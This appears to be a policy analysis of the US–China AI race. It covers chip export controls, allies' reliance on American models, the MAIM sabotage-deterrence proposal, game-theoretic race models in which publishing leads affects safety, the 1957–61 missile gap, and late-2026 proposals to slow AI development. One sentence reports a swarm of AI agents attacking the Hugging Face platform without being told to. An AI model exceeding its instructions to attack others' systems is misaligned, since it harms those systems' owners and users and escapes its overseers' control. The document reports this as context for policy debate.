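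| Evidence | Supports tighter controls | Supports looser controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese developers used in 2025 and 2026 | mostly smuggled or rented abroad | mostly chips they could get under any rules |
| Progress after February 2027 | slows at companies that lose rented chips, compared with Chinese rivals that didn't rent | no difference between the two groups |
| Chinese models after American developers block resellers | improve more slowly in the skills the companies had distilled | improve as fast as before |
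| Customers outside China | stay with American suppliers | move to Chinese or local ones |

Comparing Chinese companies with each other would be the most informative, because they all face the same leaders and the same new research. A change in China's overall lag would be less informative, because the lag could also grow if American developers sped up or if American companies succeeded in stopping distillation, which they are trying to do while BIS restricts chips.

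The November rule may also produce some of the missing data. ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies will have to identify their end users. The US government could then see how much compute Moonshot or DeepSeek rents, which its own analysts may not have known. Outsiders will learn this only if BIS publishes it.

Even good evidence might not determine the policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China during a fragile trade truce. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, rather than Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

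### Allies who depend on American models

The June order shocked most American allies more than any Chinese release. Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into two "producer states", the United States and China, and the "dependent states" that rely on their models. The producer states control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a foreign government can withdraw the dependent states' access within days. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

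The United States can also attach political conditions when it restores access. The exemptions of 26 June went to selected partners, and the United Arab Emirates had already accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American chips. Allies may therefore see a control meant for China as pressure on themselves.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Frontier models would be harder to duplicate, because a satellite system does the same job for years, while a new model falls behind within months and its successor costs more. A single frontier training cluster also draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which uses about 5 megawatts.

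They recommend a cheaper kind of independence, in which a state keeps copies of open-weight models on its own soil, with enough chips to run them, for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Important users should have at least two suppliers, preferably one from each producer state, and regularly practise switching to the open-weight model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3. At about $40,000 per chip, that is roughly $2.6 million before servers and power, though a whole government would need many such sets.

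The lag of open-weight models is a rough measure of what an ally would lose if Washington cut off its access to closed US models. An ally with the chips to run the best open-weight model would fall back about four months in general ability and six to seven months in hacking. An ally without those chips would lose far more. A lag of a few months may hardly matter for sorting alerts or reviewing code, but it could matter a great deal for finding flaws before an attacker with the newest model does.

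This fallback also depends on the two producer states. China could stop its companies from publishing weights. In July there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies responded with a joint statement defending open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite that week. If American restrictions also applied to users in allied countries, Washington could take away both their first choice and their replacement. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a hosted service.

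The June order may turn out to be an exception, since the government lifted it within weeks and American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown they can use it. They cite reports that other leading American developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. One case isn't enough to show which view is right. But an ally might want a fallback even if it thinks another shutdown is unlikely, because a few million dollars of chips would cost much less than losing a model that its hospitals or power companies depend on.

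They want allies to negotiate for published criteria, advance notice and exemptions for defenders. The United States would give up some freedom to act quickly in return for customers who trust its models. Without such guarantees, allies have a reason to want Chinese open-weight models to stay close to the frontier, which the chip rule is likely to make harder.

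## Whether knowing a rival's position makes AI races safer

Export controls and warnings to defenders work better when governments know who leads in AI, but the same knowledge can make a race more dangerous. A developer that learns how close its rival is may cut safety testing to stay ahead, and a government that learns its rival is about to win may attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how great powers might deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack would have brought ruin on the attacker too. Under MAIM, each state should be deterred because it expects the others to sabotage its project. They might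 start with covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres.

The argument has four premises. A rival's superintelligence must look so threatening that a state would take great risks to stop it, because the rival would use it to dominate or might lose control of it. States must be able to detect such a project before it succeeds. They must be able to disable it for much less than it costs to build. The state running the project must believe the threat and prefer stopping to fighting.

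Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are calling for attacks. They compare their work to Cold War studies of nuclear deterrence, and say states already have the means and the motive to threaten one another's AI projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues for cooperation between AI powers, does not count MAIM as a form of racing, because mutual threats would slow both sides down.

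#### Can states see enough?

There is reason to doubt that AI rivals can observe each other's positions. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before outsiders heard of it, few officials expected DeepSeek's R1, and even the US government may not know how much computing power Chinese developers rent abroad.

False alarms are as serious a problem as missed projects. Suppose that five of every hundred large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that a spy agency recognises 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the ordinary ones. On average, it would flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 ordinary projects, so about two-thirds of the projects it flagged would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever an agency is looking for something rare.

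The authors reply that a project on this scale needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and that states can also spy on the developers. They suggest inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a project complies, so that the inspected state could keep its secrets. This is a good answer for chips and buildings but a weaker one for new training methods, which are much easier to hide.

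#### Where is the line?

A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI capability rises a little with every release. A state could stay just below any limit its rivals had set, then take another small step, and no single step would seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors try to separate destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI, such as services for ordinary customers. They worry most about projects in which AI systems improve their successors with little human involvement, often called recursive self-improvement. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that this is a matter of degree. Developers have used AI for years to filter data and speed up chips. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor with no human intervention, which he says isn't possible yet but may be soon. Outsiders would have trouble telling where a company falls between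 these extremes, since the buildings and chips look the same.

A defender of MAIM can answer that a vague line still deters, because a state that doesn't know at what point its rival would strike has reason to stay well short of it. But that state may also fear an attack even when it thinks it is behaving normally, and may arm itself in response.

#### Would sabotage stay limited?

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to attack a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. A state that waits for better evidence may therefore wait too long, which pressures governments to act early, when they know least about the rival's progress.

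The authors answer that AI projects are fragile enough that a cyberattack could ruin a training run, so nobody would need to fire a missile. They also recommend agreeing on the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres far from cities. Their answer holds only while projects stay fragile. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on ballistic attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

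American developers are trying to become more resistant to attack. Anthropic delayed a training run in November 2026, mainly to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, and the proposed SL5 security standard would keep out most operations by the most capable states. Such security makes theft harder, but it also makes it harder for rivals to see what a developer is doing or to stop it without force. MAIM and strong security are therefore hard to combine unless states agree to inspections.

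### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a different danger, in which the competitors harm everyone by rushing. In its simple mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of teams | two or more |
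| c | a team's capability | anywhere from 0 to µ, all equally likely |
| s | the team's level of safety | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | enmity between teams | 0 (indifferent to who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |
| µ | importance of capability compared with risk-taking | above 0 |

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s, which depends only on the winner's precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

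The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

#### A wide lead and a narrow one

In one example, two teams have maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, and they know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is 1.8 and its rival's is 1.0, a lead of 0.8.

If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, its score is 0.9. The rival can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.1. Winning this way would cause a disaster about nine times in ten, but with maximum enmity the rival gets nothing if the leader wins, so it still gains by taking the risk. If the leader lowers its safety to 0.8, its score rises to 1.0. The rival could then match that score only by taking no precautions, which makes disaster certain, so it has nothing to gain. The leader wins with a 20% risk of disaster.

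If the rival's capability is 1.6, the lead is only 0.2. At a safety level of 0.8, the leader would lose to a rival at just under 0.6, and at 0.5 it would lose to a rival at just under 0.3. The two keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety level reaches 0.2, where the risk of disaster is 80%.

Both results agree with the paper's general solution, in which the leader's safety is

s = lead / e, up to a maximum of 1

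Halving the enmity to 0.5 would double the leader's safety in the narrow race to 0.4 and lower the risk to 60%.

#### Three information conditions

If each team knows only its own capability, the leader can't react to the size of its lead. It chooses a safety level of c / (en − e + 1), which in this example is half its capability, or 0.9. If no team knows even its own capability, every team chooses a safety level of µ / (en), capped at 1. In this example that level is 1, which means complete safety.

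| Rival's capability | Lead | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 1.6 | 0.2 | 0% | 10% | 80% |

Public information makes this leader safer only if its lead is above 0.9. When the lead is very wide, the leader learns that it can take every precaution without losing the race, but this removes only ten percentage points of risk. When the lead is narrow, the leader learns that any precaution could make it lose. Narrow leads are also more common, and with these settings the lead is below 1 in three-quarters of races.

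Ignorance is safer because it makes cutting safety less rewarding. A team that doesn't know where it stands can raise its chance of winning by about five percentage points if it lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a 10% chance of disaster, which cancels the gain. When teams' positions are public, the same cut can turn a certain defeat into a certain win.

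Putting different settings into Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams substantially changes the average risk over all possible capabilities.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | No information | Own capability only | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

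In the last row, where hostility is moderate and cutting corners can make up for a lack of skill, publishing everyone's capability is safer than each team knowing only its own. More teams usually increase the risk. At e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it to 60% with no information, and to about 67% whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's.

The no-information column is the least useful for policy today, because developers already have hundreds of test results for their own models and that can't be undone. The practical choice is between each developer knowing only its own position and everyone knowing everyone's, and the case against more information is much less clear in that comparison.

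### When luck decides the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop this assumption. In their version, two states compete, and state i's chance of winning depends on its performance k, which is its capability minus its safety:

P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

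Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The new quantity, m, is the decisiveness of the race. If m is low, luck matters a lot and a weaker state can win. If m is very high, the stronger performer almost always wins, as in the earlier model.

If two states with maximum enmity both know that they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/m under the formula, up to a maximum of 1.

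| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning after cutting safety by 0.1 more than the rival | Safety level both choose | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | 80% |

When luck plays a large part in who wins, even a tied race is safe, because cutting corners improves a state's chances too little to be worthwhile. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information about capabilities is less risky than private information unless decisiveness is high, meaning that luck matters little. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and when luck matters, this benefit outweighs the extra danger when they learn they are close.

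It is hard to say whether AI is a decisive race. Meta and xAI have had far more chips than their results would suggest, so results seem to depend a good deal on luck or skill that outsiders can't see. Followers also reach the leaders' old level within months, and a few weeks' lead has not yet given anyone a permanent advantage. On the other hand, Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one, as much of AI does. The race would become still more decisive if AI began to do most AI research, since a small lead could then grow quickly. Publishing who leads could therefore be fairly harmless now and become dangerous later.

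They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions while everyone shares the benefit. This version probably describes AI better than the original, since the second-best developer also runs powerful models that can escape control or fall into criminal hands.

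A wide lead can also be dangerous if the follower is bitterly hostile and has little to lose by gambling. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe add that a moderately hostile or weak follower won't use a risky technology until it has caught up.

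### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

For about four years, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In a 1958 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles within two or three years of deploying its first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories produced missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

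American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of Soviet territory, and the flights over it ended after a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960. In August a Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. American estimates of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers then fell quickly. In June 1961 intelligence agencies still thought the Soviet Union had 50 to 100, and the Air Force argued for a higher estimate. In September, with more photographs and reports from a Soviet officer spying for the West, the agencies reduced the estimate to 10 to 25. Historians usually put the real number of operational launchers at about four. The United States had dozens, plus missiles on submarines.

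The gap existed, but it was in America's favour.

The mistake cost a lot of money, though nobody can say exactly how much. Early in 1961 Kennedy sped up the Polaris submarine programme and expanded production capacity for the Minuteman missile, of which the United States eventually deployed 1,000. In 1967 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the country would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Better information did remove one reason for the build-up, but it continued for years after satellites had disproved the gap, partly because the Air Force wanted even more missiles and Congress would have resisted a small force.

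Emery-Xu and colleagues give an earlier example of the same kind of error. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to study atomic weapons, later said he would not have done so had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. In both cases the leader overestimated its rival and raced harder than it needed to. Accurate information would have shown a wide lead, and in all these models public information helps when the lead is wide.

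Accurate information could also be dangerous. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, exposed Khrushchev's bluff by announcing publicly that the United States was far ahead. Historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to repair the imbalance and partly to defend Cuba. The Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than the false belief in a gap had. The bitter, outmatched rival that Stafford and colleagues describe behaves similarly.

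Satellites later made agreements possible. When the two countries limited their missiles in 1972, each promised not to interfere with the other's means of checking. The agreement limited launchers, and satellite photographs could show how many launch sites a country had, so each side could check what the other had agreed to limit. AI capability is harder to check this way. A satellite can find a data centre and give a rough idea of its chips, but it can't show how good the models trained there are.

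### The proposals of November 2026

Calls to slow AI development had been growing since the summer. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, and said that every company and country was under heavy pressure not to slow down alone.

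In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside each company and that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He proposed this because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July without being told to. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

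On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

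#### Why six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research, so its staff can keep testing ideas with existing models and use what they learn in the later run.

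A short wait before each new model starts doing research gains more time, because the wait is repeated with every model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Step | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all office work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
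|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's case) | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

During each wait, research continues with the best model that has already finished its wait, and that model is only slightly worse. None of these steps comes near the year or two that Amodei hoped for. The forecasts are also very uncertain, since nobody has yet seen AI research become fully automated.

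Spending six weeks on security could be worthwhile even if it delays dangerous capabilities by only three days, because the next model would be trained behind better defences. But if a lead means being first to a dangerous capability, losing three days weakens Amodei's description of the delay as a large sacrifice. The six weeks may cost Anthropic more in sales if a competitor releases a better product in the meantime.

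#### OpenAI's shared limits

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on such limits together. Downes (2026) quotes their two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

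Downes, who writes about technology and education, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His complaint is fair as long as the proposal gives no thresholds and nobody is responsible for enforcing them. Commercial pressure may also shift an adjustable limit.

The race models also point to a difficulty with enforcing shared limits, which would require developers to reveal how capable their unreleased models are. This would be harmless while the agreement held, because nobody could gain by rushing, but if it collapsed, every company would know exactly how close its rivals were, and Armstrong and colleagues' narrow race would follow. Regulators could reduce this danger by collecting the figures privately and publishing only whether each company had stayed within the limit. The AI inspectors in the MAIM proposal would do much the same for states.

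### How much of a lead is enough to slow down?

Suppose a leader slows down alone and wants no more than a 5% chance of losing first place. If its 90% range for the lead extends equally far above and below its best estimate, then

lead needed = delay + half the width of the range

The estimate of Kimi K3's lag, three to seven months, allows for an error of two months either way. Hidden models could easily make the true uncertainty twice as large.

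| Step taken by the leader alone | Delay | Lead needed, error of 2 months | Lead needed, error of 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's postponed training run | 2 to 3 days | 2.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 14-day wait for every model | 37 days | 3.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 60-day wait for every model | 126 days | 6.1 months | 8.1 months |
| Slowdown of one year | 12 months | 14 months | 16 months |

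According to Amodei's figures, the leading American company is at most a few months ahead of its American rivals. That lead might be long enough for the 14-day wait, but probably not for the 60-day one. A lead of six to 12 months over China would be long enough for the 60-day wait in most cases, but a lead of about five months, as K3's results suggested, would not. On any current estimate of the lead, neither a company nor the United States could slow down by a year and be confident of staying ahead.

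For the two short steps, uncertainty about the lead matters more than the delay. Better tracking could therefore help a cautious leader, but only if its lead is long enough. A company with a two-month lead that is considering the 60-day wait would probably learn that its lead is too short.

The calculation is too pessimistic in that a leader that slows down also slows its followers somewhat, because Chinese developers copy American methods and train on American models' outputs. Export controls might also lengthen the lead. But a rival that sees the leader slowing down may invest more, and in that respect the calculation is too optimistic.

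People disagree about how much first place is worth. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice badly inadequate.

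An agreement to slow down together reduces the lead each developer needs. If a law slowed every American developer equally, Anthropic would not have to worry about losing its lead of a few months over OpenAI, and only the lead over China would matter. If China also slowed down, even evenly matched competitors could take more care. Armstrong and colleagues likewise recommend building trust and making agreements to escape the equilibrium in their model.

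Such agreements depend more on knowing what rivals are doing about safety than on knowing their rank. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the company's announcement. The evaluators Amodei wants inside every company could check without telling competitors how good the next model is.
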